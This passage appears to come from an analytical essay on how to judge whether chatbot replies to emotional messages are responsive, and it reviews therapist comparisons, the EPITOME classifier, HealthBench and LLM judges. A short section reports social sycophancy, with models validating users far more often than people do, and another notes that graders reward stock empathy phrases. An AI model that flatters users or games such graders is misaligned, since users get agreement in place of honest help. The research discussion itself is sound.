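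The therapists then read the conversations with ChatGPT, Pi and Replika. They often praised the validation and reflections, but their main complaint was that the chatbots gave advice without finding out enough first. One pointed out that nobody had established whether the man met his girlfriend last week or three years ago. Another said that in some traditional families the father has the final say, so advice to reason with the parents could show that the chatbot didn't understand the situation. Both gaps pass the practical check. Asking how this family makes decisions would also avoid guessing from a stereotype.

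One therapist liked some of Replika's suggestions but wanted them phrased as questions, to make the client think. Advice phrased as a question may therefore be better than an instruction, even though it explores very little.

One important limit of the comparison is that the user's messages were scripted. The next message was the same whatever anyone had asked, so no question could lead to a better reply. The therapists asked anyway, presumably because that is how they work. Another limit is that the therapists were doing their normal job, while the chatbots were general assistants and companions. The results show that therapists and the chatbots of 2024 differed in approach, but the study wasn't designed to test which approach helps people more.

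### When a question gets in the way

A reply doesn't necessarily improve with each added question. Three in a row can feel like filling in a form and leave the user to do most of the work of the conversation. Motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that helps people find their own reasons to change, has a measure of this balance. Trained coders or software count the reflections in a session (statements that give back what the client said or meant) and divide by the number of questions.

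The coding system is called MITI, short for Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity. An earlier version of its manual, by Moyers (2010), describes it as a way to judge how well a practitioner uses the method and to give feedback that improves their skill. Lyssn's *MITI Metrics Guide*, published by a company that makes software for assessing therapy sessions, gives these benchmarks:

| Measure | Fair | Good |
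|---|---|---|
| Reflections per question | 1 | 2 |
| Share of reflections that are complex | 40% | 50% |

A simple reflection conveys only basic understanding, while a complex one adds substantial meaning or emphasis to what the client said. A session meets the benchmarks for "good" if it has at least two reflections per question and at least half of its reflections are complex.

The ratio is meant for sessions, and the hospice replies show why it would work poorly for a single message. Reply B has two reflections (the summary and "this feels like too much") and one question, which is good by the benchmark. Reply C has one reflection and one question, which is only fair. Reply A has no questions, so its ratio is undefined. Reply C does better on the second measure because its one reflection adds the conflict between duty and job, while at least half of what Reply B reflects is plain summary.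 A grader that used only the ratio would wrongly prefer Reply B to Reply C.

The benchmarks are still a useful warning against maximising exploration. They also fit the approach of Rogers's facilitator, who offered guesses for the man to correct. A tentative reflection can bring out new information, and a user who doesn't feel like answering can ignore it.

In a crisis, the type of question matters more than the number. When the user in the second scenario became suicidal, Scholich and colleagues' therapists wanted the chatbots to stop asking open-ended questions. The therapists would have asked directly whether the person had a plan, had the means to carry it out, or had attempted suicide before, and they would have told the person to go to an emergency department or call for help. These questions pass the practical check because the answers determine how urgent the response must be. Asking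 "How does that make you feel?" could waste time that the person doesn't have. The chatbots did little to assess risk, and their tone was gentle when the therapists wanted firmness.

Other people just want to be heard. If the hospice message ended with "I don't need advice, I just had to tell someone," the question about days or months would address a decision the user hadn't asked for help with. An acknowledgement, perhaps with a tentative reading of what makes the week so hard, would respect the request. If it isn't clear what the user wants, a supporter can ask whether they would like help with the practical side or would rather just talk. This is still an offer to talk, but unlike "Do you want to talk about it?" it gives the user a choice between two options that call for quite different replies.

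### Tests with only one reply

Many test sets contain only a message and one reply, so the judge never sees what happens next. Using the values from the earlier table, suppose a reply that only asks about the prognosis is worth 9 if the user answers and gets the right advice, but 3 if they never write back. Advising travel tonight without asking is worth 7 straight away. Asking is then better if users answer more than two thirds of the time. But in a test with one reply, the user never answers, so asking is worth 3, guessing is worth 7, and the test favors models that guess.

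In *When ELIZA meets therapists*, 830 participants read responses to short descriptions of problems in couple therapy, some written by 13 therapists and some by ChatGPT. They generally rated ChatGPT's responses higher on key principles of psychotherapy. But therapists who would normally spend the first session asking questions can't show much of their skill at doing so in a response to a written description.

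Some researchers deal with the problem by not measuring questions. In *Empathy Applicability Modeling for General Health Queries*, Randhawa, Raza and colleagues (2026) wanted to predict from a patient's written question whether the doctor's answer should include empathy. With their Empathy Applicability Framework, they judge separately whether a question calls for each of two elements of EPITOME, emotional reactions and interpretations. For example, severe distress or worry about a relative calls for an emotional reaction, but a purely factual question or a routine matter doesn't. The researchers deliberately leave out explorations because the doctor sends only one answer and, they argue, must decide whether acknowledgement or understanding is warranted before exploring further.

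That order is sensible when the patient's feelings are clear, but the researchers' own results suggest that they often aren't. Two annotators labelled 1,296 patient messages and agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.52 for emotional reactions and 0.40 for interpretations. One of the researchers then reviewed 50 messages from the two categories that involve implied distress. In more than half, a reader could reasonably either infer distress or see a plain request for facts. In a message about pain and the menstrual cycle, the female annotator saw distressing uncertainty, while the male annotator saw a factual question about a diagnosis. The patient could have settled this in a sentence if asked. The framework therefore leaves out exploration in just the cases where a brief question would help the doctor decide what kind of answer to give.

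HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations published by OpenAI, shows that a test with one reply can give credit for asking. Each conversation ends with a message from the user, and the model writes the next reply. According to Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, one of its seven themes is context-seeking, which covers whether a model notices that important clinical details are missing and asks for them. Physicians write a list of criteria for each conversation, and each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. The score is

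(points for all the criteria the reply meets) / (sum of the positive points available),

with anything below 0 raised to 0. A physician can decide in advance that a detail is missing and give points to any reply that asks for it. The grader doesn't need to see the patient's answer, because the physician has already judged that it would matter.

Criteria can also give credit for not asking. In one example, a clinician writes that a patient with drug-resistant tuberculosis is getting worse quickly and their oxygen is still dropping. One criterion gives 5 points for a relevant response that doesn't seek unnecessary context, and another gives 5 points for recommending emergency referral early and clearly. The reply meets only the first, so it scores 5 out of 10. In another example, the user demands a final answer about what is causing their headache and refuses to give any more information. No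 criterion requires a question, and the reply gets its points for admitting uncertainty and recommending professional advice.

Ravichandran and colleagues work for Synduct, which used HealthBench to test its own medical assistant, DR. INFO. In results updated in February 2026, they report an overall score of 0.68 on the 1,000 hardest conversations, compared with 0.46 for GPT-5, 0.42 for GPT-5.2 and 0.40 for GPT-5.1, all now older models. A company's evaluation of its own product needs independent confirmation, and overall scores don't show how often a system asked for missing details. The closest figure is DR. INFO's 0.62 for "Context Seeking", its second-lowest score after completeness. However, the corresponding HealthBench category, context awareness, also covers adapting to the user's role, their region and the earlier conversation. A system could score fairly well by using the details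 it already had, and still ask very few questions.

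## What does the reply offer beyond validation?

Even when a supporter has nothing to ask, a reply can give the user something they hadn't said or thought of. Five kinds of content count as going beyond validation:

| Kind of content | Example for the hospice message |
|---|---|
| An inference the user didn't state | "It sounds as if being with him conflicts with keeping your job." |
| Relevant information | "Hospice staff can often give families a rough idea of how long someone has." |
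| A different way to see the event | "Taking a day to sort things out at work wouldn't mean you had abandoned him." |
| A practical step | "Ask your manager this morning whether you can take unpaid leave." |
| A disagreement | "I wouldn't resign before asking about unpaid leave." |

The last example assumes that the user has talked about resigning, because the original message contains nothing to dispute. A friend can also offer company, while a language model can only suggest something like a walk. In the University of Manchester's *AI chatbots can be as effective as humans at emotional support* (2026), Sarah Walker, a psychologist at Durham University, says of people who suggest a walk, "We don't just suggest the walk, we go on it."

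### The deletion test

One way to find this content is to delete everything else:

1. Split the reply into phrases, since one sentence may both validate and advise.
2. Delete the phrases that only validate the user's feelings.
3. Delete the phrases that only express sympathy.
4. Delete the phrases that only repeat what the user said.
5. Read what is left and decide whether the user could do anything with it.

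| Reply | Words left | What is left |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 of 24 | "Please be gentle with yourself." |
| B | 5 of 36 | "How are you holding up?" |
| C | 36 of 41 | The conflict between father and job, the need to choose soon, and the question about days or months |

What remains of Reply A is phrased as advice but doesn't tell the user what to do. Reply B loses its whole summary. Almost any list of troubles implies "this feels like too much", though a generous reader might keep that phrase because the user never said it. Reply C loses only its condolences.

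Step 4 is the hardest to apply, because an inference can look like a paraphrase. Gueorguieva and colleagues label both as paraphrasing, so a program that used their labels to decide what to delete would remove the best sentence in Reply C. A better rule is to delete a sentence only if the user's message already contains everything in it. The user mentioned the sister's request and the lack of leave, but didn't say that the two together force a choice.

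The number of words left after removing the validation shouldn't be used to score a reply. A list of ten tips would keep all its words, and so would terrible advice such as "Stop speaking to your sister".

### Burleson's levels of comforting

The communication researcher Brant Burleson ranked comforting messages by how person-centred they are, meaning how far they acknowledge, explain and legitimise the distressed person's feelings. His hierarchy has nine levels in three groups. The examples here apply it to the hospice message.

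| Group | What the message does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Criticises the feelings, disputes them or ignores them | "He's had a long life, so there's no point getting upset." |
| Middle | Recognises the feelings indirectly, through distraction, sympathy or an explanation of the event | "I'm sorry. Try to keep busy until you know more." |
| High | Acknowledges the feelings openly and elaborates on them, and at the highest level sets them in a wider context | "You want to be with him, so every day at work may feel like a day taken from him. You might feel torn whatever you chose, because he and the job both matter to you." |

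A message at the highest level passes the deletion test because it explains why the user feels torn, which the user's own message doesn't do. Reply A accepts the user's feelings but doesn't elaborate on them, so it belongs at the bottom of the high group at best. Reply C is difficult to place because it explains the user's dilemma well but doesn't name a feeling. Its question about the prognosis wouldn't raise its level. Like EPITOME, which gives no credit for advice, the hierarchy was made for emotional support and undervalues practical help.

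A 2012 meta-analysis by Andrew High and James Dillard found that people rated more person-centred messages as better support, and that these messages were associated with better outcomes for recipients. This supports the hierarchy as a whole. But messages in the low group dismiss people's feelings, and almost anything is better than that. A correlation across all the levels is therefore weaker evidence about the comparison that matters most for language models, between stock sympathy and an explanation that fits the person.

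Research on how people manage each other's emotions supports both listening and saying something new. In *What do we do to help others feel better?*, MacCann, Double and colleagues compared eight strategies. Making the person feel valued, listening receptively and helping them see the situation differently were most strongly linked to wellbeing and relationship quality. When the researchers followed 150 people in daily life, helping the person see the situation differently and using humour were the most effective strategies.

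### The Manchester and Durham experiments

Yuhui Chen, Belén López-Pérez and Sarah Walker, of the universities of Manchester and Durham, tested directly whether validation explains why people often prefer comforting messages from AI. Their preprint, *A Digital Shoulder to Cry On*, describes four samples:

| Purpose | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the strategies in human and AI messages | 279 | The strategies were largely the same |
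| Compare the messages' effects | 309 | AI messages improved emotions more and seemed more supportive |
| Test validation as the explanation | 196 | It didn't explain the greater improvement |
| Test actionable support as the explanation | 188 | It was a key factor |

The version published in the journal *Emotion* has five studies and 1,233 participants. In their article for CNA, Walker and López-Pérez describe two experiments on actionable support, while the preprint has only one. They also describe a comparison of effects with 390 participants, which appears to be the one listed with 309 in the preprint. The preprint's figures may therefore differ from the final ones.

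The validation tested was a sentence such as "I totally understand why you feel sad." According to the University of Manchester, adding or removing it made no difference to how helpful the messages were. An earlier abstract of the same preprint reports that how supportive participants found a message predicted emotional improvement, while validation did not. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because people who feel better after reading a message are likely to call it supportive.

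The experiment counts against the idea that AI messages comfort people better mainly because they say "I understand." It doesn't show that validation is useless, since an experiment with 196 people can miss a small effect. Taking someone's problem seriously enough to suggest a remedy also implies that being upset about it is reasonable, so deleting the explicit validation may not remove all of it.

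Actionable support did better. The researchers define it as specific tactics a person can carry out, such as a breathing technique, step-by-step help with seeing the situation differently, or a practical next step. Messages containing it seemed more comforting and improved some emotions, whether a human or an AI had written them. When human messages offered comparable help, participants judged them just as supportive as the AI messages. The AI's advantage therefore seems to come from a way of writing that people could adopt too.

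Messages with usable suggestions also tend to be longer, and the extra length could have explained the result. *Zamiast "nie martw się"* (2026), an article on the Polish technology site Spider's Web, reports that the researchers made the messages equally long in the last experiment and still found the effect. This control is important, but a news report is a weak source for it.

The hospice message is quite unlike anything in these experiments. The participants imagined everyday troubles such as missing out on a promotion or coming home to a flatmate's mess, and the researchers deliberately left out depression, trauma and suicidal thoughts. The AI messages came from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all since replaced. They had no reliable advantage over the human messages for sadness, which is probably a large part of what someone with a dying father feels. For fear, they made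 people calmer than the human messages did but didn't reduce the fear itself any more. The human messages came from strangers or were representative examples, so nobody compared the models with a friend who knew the father.

### Specific instructions that suit everybody

In these experiments, an actionable suggestion is "specific" if it is detailed enough to follow, which is not what the word means in the specificity test. "Take four slow breaths" is more specific than "calm down" in this sense, but it would suit a burglary, a missed promotion and the hospice equally well. Spider's Web illustrates actionable advice with several such steps, including separating facts from assumptions, writing thoughts down, leaving a decision until tomorrow and preparing three questions before talking to the boss. Only the last depends on anything about the user's life, and it would suit anyone who has a boss.

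A fourth reply to the hospice message shows the problem:

Reply D: "Breathe in for four counts and out for six. Write down what you can control and what you can't. If things don't improve, consider talking to a therapist."

The deletion test removes nothing from Reply D. All 28 words are advice, so it keeps a larger share of its text than Reply C does. But someone going through a divorce could follow every instruction in it. The words left after deletion therefore have to pass the swap test as well:

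| Reply | Is there content beyond validation? | Does that content depend on the situation? |
|---|---|---|
| A | Barely | No |
| B | Only a question | No |
| C | Yes | Yes |
| D | Yes | No |

Without the second column, most of the replies that made language models look formulaic would meet the criterion. Advice is a regular part of the template, and Gueorguieva and colleagues found it in more than half of each model's replies. Its presence is therefore very weak evidence that the model took the situation into account.

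Referrals need the same treatment. "Consider talking to a therapist" can follow almost any sad message, so a grader should not treat a stock referral like this as evidence of responsiveness. But if a user has described a plan to kill themselves, telling them to call emergency services now is the most important part of the reply. A grader should give credit for it because the danger calls for it, even though everyone in that position should hear the same thing.

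Reply D might still help, even though it is formulaic. The Manchester and Durham results suggest that people feel better after reading usable steps, and slow breathing can help without any mention of the user's father. To be responsive, the reply would need a step based on the user's circumstances, such as "Before you call your manager, write down the earliest flight, how long you'd be away and which work can wait." That step is as easy to follow as the breathing exercise, but it wouldn't suit someone with a different problem, such as a burglary.

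### When more advice is worse

The CNA article suggests asking whether the person wants advice and, if so, offering one manageable step rather than a long list. It cites a 2024 study as evidence that people may feel less heard when a reply makes too many suggestions.

That study seems to be *AI can help people feel heard* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024), whose abstract makes a more cautious claim. Outside raters found that AI was better than people at concentrating on emotional support and avoiding excessive practical suggestions, which the researchers say "may be less effective" for making someone feel heard. This is a plausible explanation of why the AI responses did well, but it is not a test of whether six suggestions make people feel less heard than one.

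The finding can also be reconciled with the study by Scholich and colleagues, in which chatbots made more than twice as many suggestions as therapists did. Yin and colleagues didn't compare AI with therapists, who train themselves to hold back advice. A model could easily give less advice than an untrained person and more than a therapist.

Feeling heard and feeling calmer are different outcomes, so the conflict with the Manchester and Durham experiments is smaller than it seems. Someone who gets six good breathing exercises may calm down and still think nobody listened. If the hospice user has only one decision to make tonight, a single step towards it is probably better for both outcomes.

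### Seeing the event differently, and disagreeing

A supporter can also change how someone sees an event, which psychologists call cognitive reappraisal. *Skill but not Effort Drive GPT Overperformance over Humans in Cognitive Reframing* defines it as finding several meanings in an emotional situation and choosing one that makes the emotion less intense. In its first study, trained people and GPT-4 wrote reappraisals for made-up situations, and outside raters preferred GPT-4's. This suggests that models can write reappraisals well, at least when they are asked to and the situations are made up.

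Reappraisal can be formulaic too. "Every setback is a chance to grow" could be said about almost any problem, and would be cruel to say to the hospice user. *Large Language Models are Capable of Offering Cognitive Reappraisal, if Guided* (Zhan, Zheng and colleagues) describes reappraisal as aimed at the particular negative judgements a person makes about their situation, so a supporter has to know what those judgements are. "Taking a day to sort things out at work wouldn't mean you had abandoned him" helps if the user fears abandoning him, but not if they are angry with the sister instead.

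Validation may make a new view easier to accept. *Managing Anger* (Li and Shih, 2026) tested whether adding emotional validation improves reappraisal delivered by AI. In the preregistered study, 1,208 participants recalled an incident at work. According to UCLA Anderson Review, a chatbot that expressed empathy scored 3.8, compared with 3.45 for one that gave only facts. Participants also thought the empathic chatbot was more expert and felt more connected to it, so validation wasn't the only influence.

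This is compatible with the Manchester and Durham result, because those experiments tested whether validation explained the advantage of AI messages over human ones, while Li and Shih studied how to make an AI's attempt at reappraisal more effective. Anger may also be a special case, because an angry person who hears another view of the event first can think the AI is taking the other side. The deletion test is meant for examining a reply, and its results don't justify sending users the stripped version.

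Of the things a reply can offer beyond validation, disagreement is the most likely to be crowded out by a habit of validating. In work on what they call social sycophancy, Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) compared how models and people answered open-ended requests for personal advice. The models offered emotional validation in roughly three quarters of their answers, and people in about a fifth. In the template study, too, the newer models validated more often (in 89% to 96% of replies) than the forum commenters did.

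These rates don't show how much of the validation was wrong, since people on the internet may well validate too little. But a user can learn something from hearing that their reaction makes sense only if the supporter would sometimes have said otherwise. The Association for Psychological Science reports a related worry among researchers, that constantly agreeable support could weaken human connection if it replaces real relationships. One-off ratings can't test for this long-term effect.

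Suppose the hospice user adds, "I'm going to hand in my notice tonight." A reply could say, "That makes sense. Family comes first." It could also say, "Of course you want to be there. I'd still ask about unpaid leave before you resign, because you can't easily undo it." Both replies validate the user's wish to be with their father. If the validation is deleted, only a proverb remains of the first reply, but the second still gives the user a reason to ask about unpaid leave before resigning. The second is also more likely to annoy the user, who may have already asked.

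### When acknowledgement is enough

Some good replies contain nothing beyond acknowledgement. If the user writes two weeks later, "The funeral was yesterday. It went well, and I wanted somebody to know," a friend might answer, "I'm glad it went well, and I'm glad you told me." The deletion test leaves nothing of this reply, but adding a tip about grief would make it worse, because it would treat good news as a problem to solve. So the criterion should apply only when the message gives some sign that the user wants or needs more than acknowledgement.

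Chi et al. (2026) studied 178,800 Reddit posts and found that people who are venting use measurably different language from people seeking advice. A supporter can often use these differences to tell which someone wants, and can ask when the message is unclear. But someone venting about a brutal week may also need practical help, for example if they missed a deadline and could lose their job.

Acknowledgement can also do harm. The same researchers separately scored how much GPT-5.3's replies calmed distress and how much they escalated it. Replies to venting did more of both, and ordinary raters tended to miss the escalation. If the hospice user complained that the sister kept pressing them to come home, "It makes sense that you're angry" would accept the feeling, while "She has no right to put this on you" would take sides in a family quarrel based on one person's account. Both might get the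 same high rating for empathy, but the second could make things harder for the user, who may have to sit beside the sister at the hospice the next day.

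## Do existing graders take the user's situation into account?

"She has no right to put this on you" can help the user or make a family quarrel worse, depending on the situation. To score it properly, a grader has to use the user's message as well as the reply. Many graders receive both texts but may not use both. Researchers have checked this in two ways with the classifier that Sharma and colleagues trained on the EPITOME labels. One test removes the user's message and measures how much worse the classifier performs. The other puts supportive phrases into conversations they don't fit and checks whether the classifier still gives them credit.

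### The EPITOME classifier without the post

The classifier has two encoders, one for the post and one for the reply. Each is a program that turns every word of its text into a list of 768 numbers reflecting what the word means in that sentence. Both encoders began as copies of RoBERTa, a language model from 2019. The researchers then trained them further on 6.4 million posts and 18 million replies from TalkLife.

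An attention step connects the reply to the post. For each word of the reply, the classifier gives every word of the post a weight, takes the weighted average of the post's numbers, and adds it to the numbers for the reply word. If R holds the numbers for the reply and S those for the post, the result is

H = R + softmax(R Sᵀ / √768) S,

where softmax turns the weights for each reply word into shares that add up to 1. The last step uses H to choose a level (none, weak or strong) and to highlight the words that justify it. There is a separate copy of the classifier for each of the three mechanisms. The post can affect the result only through the second term of the formula, and training may leave that term with little influence.

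To see how much the post contributed, Sharma and colleagues also trained a version that had only the reply.

| Platform and mechanism | Accuracy with post | Accuracy without | F1 with post | F1 without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TalkLife, emotional reactions | 79.9 | 79.4 | 74.3 | 73.5 |
| TalkLife, interpretations | 87.5 | 86.0 | 67.5 | 63.2 |
| TalkLife, explorations | 86.9 | 86.2 | 73.5 | 70.8 |
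| Reddit, emotional reactions | 79.4 | 79.2 | 74.5 | 71.5 |
| Reddit, interpretations | 84.0 | 83.6 | 62.6 | 62.4 |
| Reddit, explorations | 92.6 | 91.7 | 72.6 | 64.6 |

Removing the post lowered accuracy by only 0.6 to 1.5 points on TalkLife and by less than 1 point on Reddit. But accuracy is a poor guide when one label is much more common than the others. About 84% of the labelled Reddit replies contain no exploration, so a program that labelled every reply "none" would be about 84% accurate.

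F1 corrects for this. For each level, it combines precision (of the replies the classifier put at that level, the share that belong there) with recall (of the replies that belong there, the share the classifier found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The F1 scores in the table are averages over the three levels, multiplied by 100. A program that always answered "none" would have an F1 of about 0.91 for that level and 0 for the other two, so its score in the table would be about 30. On Reddit explorations, two of the older models Sharma and colleagues tried had an accuracy of 85.6% and an F1 of 30.7, the scores a program would get if it never found an exploration.

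The largest fall in F1 was for Reddit explorations, from 72.6 to 64.6. An exploration asks about something the post doesn't state, so a grader plausibly needs the post to recognize one. However, only 104 of the 3,081 Reddit replies had a weak exploration. The test set was a fifth of the data, so it had about 21 of these replies, and they determine a third of the average. The score also fell to about 65 when the researchers instead removed the attention step, the training on highlighted words, or the extra training on TalkLife. The drop may therefore reflect the instability of this score more than the value of the post.

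Removing the post affected the highlighting more. For emotional reactions on TalkLife, the F1 for individual words fell from 68.5 to 61.1.

The classifier's typical errors include labelling the stock phrase "You are not alone" as a strong interpretation, although it doesn't describe what the person feels. As mentioned earlier, the classifier also mistook offers to talk for explorations. It missed short expressions of sympathy in replies that were mostly instructions, such as "Sorry to hear that!" followed by a list of things to try. A reward based on this classifier would sometimes reinforce generic comforting phrases.

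The small effect of removing the post resembles the result of Rennie, Burke and Toukmanian, whose raters gave counsellors similar scores with the client's words erased. The labels may hardly depend on the post, since annotators could agree that a reply named a feeling without considering whether it was the right one. Or the labels may depend on the post in ways the classifier failed to learn. Removing the post can't show which explanation is right, because the replies in the data are real and most of them presumably fit their posts. Few of them would offer condolences for a promotion, for example, so the classifier had few examples of this kind of mistake to learn from or be tested on.

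### Stock phrases in the wrong conversation

Lee, Kummerfeld and colleagues tested the classifier more directly in *Empathy Identification Systems are not Accurately Accounting for Context* (2023). (This is a different team from the Lee and colleagues who compared replies to 15 Reddit posts.) Lee and Kummerfeld's team first built a much simpler grader that never receives the post.

For each mechanism, their grader stores the phrases that annotators had highlighted in the training data, such as "I'm sorry" or "What happened?". It compares every sentence of a new reply with every stored phrase and keeps the highest similarity:

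m(y) = the largest value of sim(r, z), for any sentence r in the reply y and any stored phrase z.

A second program turns the three similarities, one per mechanism, into levels. In the earlier notation, a grader's score is a(y) + b(x, y), and here b is zero by construction. The table compares the two graders on the Reddit data.

| Mechanism | Accuracy, EPITOME classifier | Accuracy, reply only | F1, EPITOME classifier | F1, reply only |
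|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reactions | 79.4 | 88.3 | 74.5 | 59.5 |
| Interpretations | 84.0 | 92.7 | 62.6 | 62.7 |
| Explorations | 92.6 | 95.3 | 72.6 | 61.5 |

The simple grader was more accurate on all three mechanisms, but its F1 was 15 points lower for emotional reactions and 11 points lower for explorations, probably because it was worse at finding the rarer levels. The researchers call the overall performance comparable, which is a little generous. But a grader can clearly get most of these labels right without any information about the person who wrote the post.

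Their result for highlighting is less convincing. The simple grader's word-level F1 for emotional reactions was 70.3, compared with 53.6 for the EPITOME classifier, and the researchers present this 16.7-point gain as a major finding. But a baseline that always gave the most common answer, which here presumably means highlighting nothing, scored 67.0, so it achieved most of the same gain.

Lee and colleagues also found that, for some mechanisms, the simple grader could match or beat the EPITOME classifier at highlighting with only three stored phrases per mechanism. For explorations, the three were "Why?", "What happened?" and "Why do you feel like that?" The researchers chose the phrases by looking at which ones mattered on the test data, and they caution that the result may not hold elsewhere.

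They then used these phrases to test the EPITOME classifier itself. They took 1,000 random conversations from PersonaChat, a collection of small talk, and 1,000 from a collection of technical support chats about the Ubuntu operating system. Into each reply they inserted one of the three phrases for a given mechanism. Most of the resulting replies made no sense, such as software advice with "I feel you" in the middle. The table shows how many of each 1,000 replies the classifier labelled as empathic.

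| Inserted phrase | PersonaChat | Ubuntu support |
|---|---|---|
| One of three emotional reactions | 997 | 992 |
| One of three explorations | 969 | 994 |
| One of three interpretations | 695 | 444 |
| Always "I feel the same way" | 990 | 989 |

The rest of the conversation made almost no difference to the grades for emotional reactions and explorations. One could defend the result for emotional reactions, because a technician who writes "I'm sorry" may well be expressing concern. The result for explorations is harder to defend, because an exploration has to be about a person's feelings or experiences, and "What happened?" in a support chat is a question about a computer.

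The interpretation results are more mixed than the researchers' summary suggests. The classifier almost always accepted "I feel the same way". If the three phrases appeared equally often in the mixed condition, it must have accepted the other two ("I know how you feel" and "I understand how you feel") in only about 55% of the PersonaChat replies and 17% of the Ubuntu ones. Something other than the phrase therefore affected the label, possibly the message or the rest of the reply, since both differed between the two collections.

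This is close to a swap test of the grader, and an easy one, because the new conversations had nothing to do with mental health. A classifier that finds an exploration in a conversation about software is unlikely to lower Reply C's score when the user has not spoken to their father for nine years. Lee and colleagues suggest that future benchmarks include cases such as "That's terrible, I'm sorry" in answer to "I got promoted!", where a grader can tell that the reply is wrong only by reading the user's message.

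Their conclusion is about empathy recognition systems in general, but they tested the effect of inserting phrases on only one classifier, built in 2020. That classifier has been influential, though, and they cite four papers that used EPITOME models to build or evaluate systems that write empathic replies. Stock phrases may have raised the scores in any of those papers.

### Do language-model judges agree with experts?

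A language-model judge should have an advantage here because it was trained on far more text than any classifier of this kind. Current models can recognize that a promotion is good news, but a judge may not use that ability when it scores empathy.

The most detailed comparison with people comes from Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*. They took 50 conversations from each of four datasets, 200 in all, and used the rating questions that belonged to each dataset, 21 in total:

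- EPITOME, with its three mechanisms, applied to Reddit posts and replies.
- Empathetic Dialogues, the crowdworker conversations mentioned earlier, with one question about empathy and two about relevance and fluency.
- Perceived Empathy, with nine questions, from the study by Yin and colleagues on feeling heard.
- Lend an Ear, with six questions, in which people had four minutes to comfort a partner who described a problem at work.

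Three communication specialists, all co-authors of the paper, rated every conversation, as did Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which newer models have since replaced. Most of the crowdworkers' ratings came from the original datasets.

The table gives agreement as weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa for rating scales that penalises a two-point disagreement four times as heavily as a one-point disagreement. The first column is the median kappa for the three pairs of experts. The other two compare Gemini's and the crowdworkers' ratings with the experts' median rating.

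| What the raters judged | Experts with each other | Gemini with experts | Crowd with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explorations (EPITOME) | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Encouraging elaboration (Lend an Ear) | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Interpretations (EPITOME) | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| Demonstrating understanding (Lend an Ear) | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| Making the person feel understood (Perceived Empathy) | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
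| Understanding the person's feelings (Empathetic Dialogues) | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Emotional reactions (EPITOME) | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Emotional support (Perceived Empathy) | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| Validating emotions (Lend an Ear) | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Making the person feel validated, affirmed, accepted, cared for or seen (Perceived Empathy, five items) | 0.55–0.65 | 0.45–0.63 | 0.14–0.19 |
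| Dismissing emotions (Lend an Ear) | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Practical advice (Perceived Empathy) | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Unsolicited advice (Lend an Ear) | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| Effort put into the reply (Perceived Empathy) | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.34 |
| Shifting the focus to oneself (Lend an Ear) | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| Relevance (Empathetic Dialogues) | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.56 |
| Fluency (Empathetic Dialogues) | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.35 |

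Across all 21 items, median agreement was 0.58 among the experts, 0.60 between Gemini and the experts, and 0.33 between crowdworkers and the experts. Kumar and colleagues conclude that language models are nearly as reliable as experts and more reliable than crowdworkers.

The comparison somewhat favours Gemini. Each expert in the first column was compared with one other expert, but Gemini was compared with the median of three, which evens out individual quirks. This may be why Gemini reached 0.59 on interpretations when the experts reached only 0.29 with each other. The higher figure doesn't mean that Gemini understood interpretations better than the experts did.

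Asking was easier to judge than understanding, for human raters and models alike. The experts agreed well on explorations and encouraging elaboration, and so did Gemini. The supplement, which uses a slightly different set of Gemini results, reports scores between 0.77 and 0.88 for all three models on explorations. On interpretations, Gemini and Claude scored just over 0.5 and GPT-4o only 0.26. Kumar and colleagues explain that experts agree most where the wording gives clear evidence, such as a question or advice. To judge understanding, a rater has to form a view of the speaker's intentions and the listener's feelings.

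The results also cast doubt on the labels behind the EPITOME classifier, because the crowd ratings for that dataset are the original annotators' labels. The experts agreed with the annotators quite well about emotional reactions but much less about the other two mechanisms. The annotators found strong interpretations in 50% of the sampled conversations, while the experts found them in 20%. When one reply asked, "Anyone in your life you could reach out to?", the annotator rated it a strong exploration, but the experts rated it weak because it was superficial and sent the person elsewhere for support. A classifier that reproduced these labels perfectly would still overrate replies by the experts' standards.

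Experts' judgments also differ from what recipients feel. For six of the Perceived Empathy items, the recipients had also rated the replies. Median agreement with the recipients was 0.33 for crowdworkers and only 0.11 for experts. Kumar and colleagues suspect that crowdworkers agree more with recipients because both groups give inflated ratings. Even so, a judge that matches experts measures expressed empathy, and these figures give little reason to think it also measures perceived empathy.

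### Agreement without reading the message

High agreement with experts doesn't show that a judge took the user's message into account. Suppose experts read 100 replies and decide that 50 show understanding. Another five make an equally definite statement about the person's feelings but misread the message, and the remaining 45 make no such statement. A judge that never receives the message and approves every definite statement will approve 55 replies, including all five misreadings. It will disagree with the experts only on those five, which gives a kappa of 0.90, higher than any figure in the table above.

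These numbers are invented, but the real conversations have the same structure. Kumar and colleagues always showed the judge a reply with the message it answered and never swapped the messages. A judge can tell from the reply alone whether it contains a question, gives advice or turns to the supporter's own life. Gemini did well on all of these, so it could have reached its high agreement on explorations without using the person's message.

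The items that depend most on the message offer some hints. Relevance measures whether the reply was on topic and suited the conversation, and Gemini's kappa for it was only 0.23, less than half the experts' figure. Gemini did worst on dismissing emotions, with a kappa of 0.17, though the supplement gives between 0.11 and 0.14 for all three models. One reply said that we all wish things were different. Experts considered it dismissive because it treated one person's bad experience as something that happens to everyone, although it sounds sympathetic when read on its own.

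These are only hints, however, because a few disagreements are enough to lower kappa if nearly all the replies in a sample are relevant and few are dismissive. The relevance result is also unstable, since the supplement gives 0.45 for Gemini.

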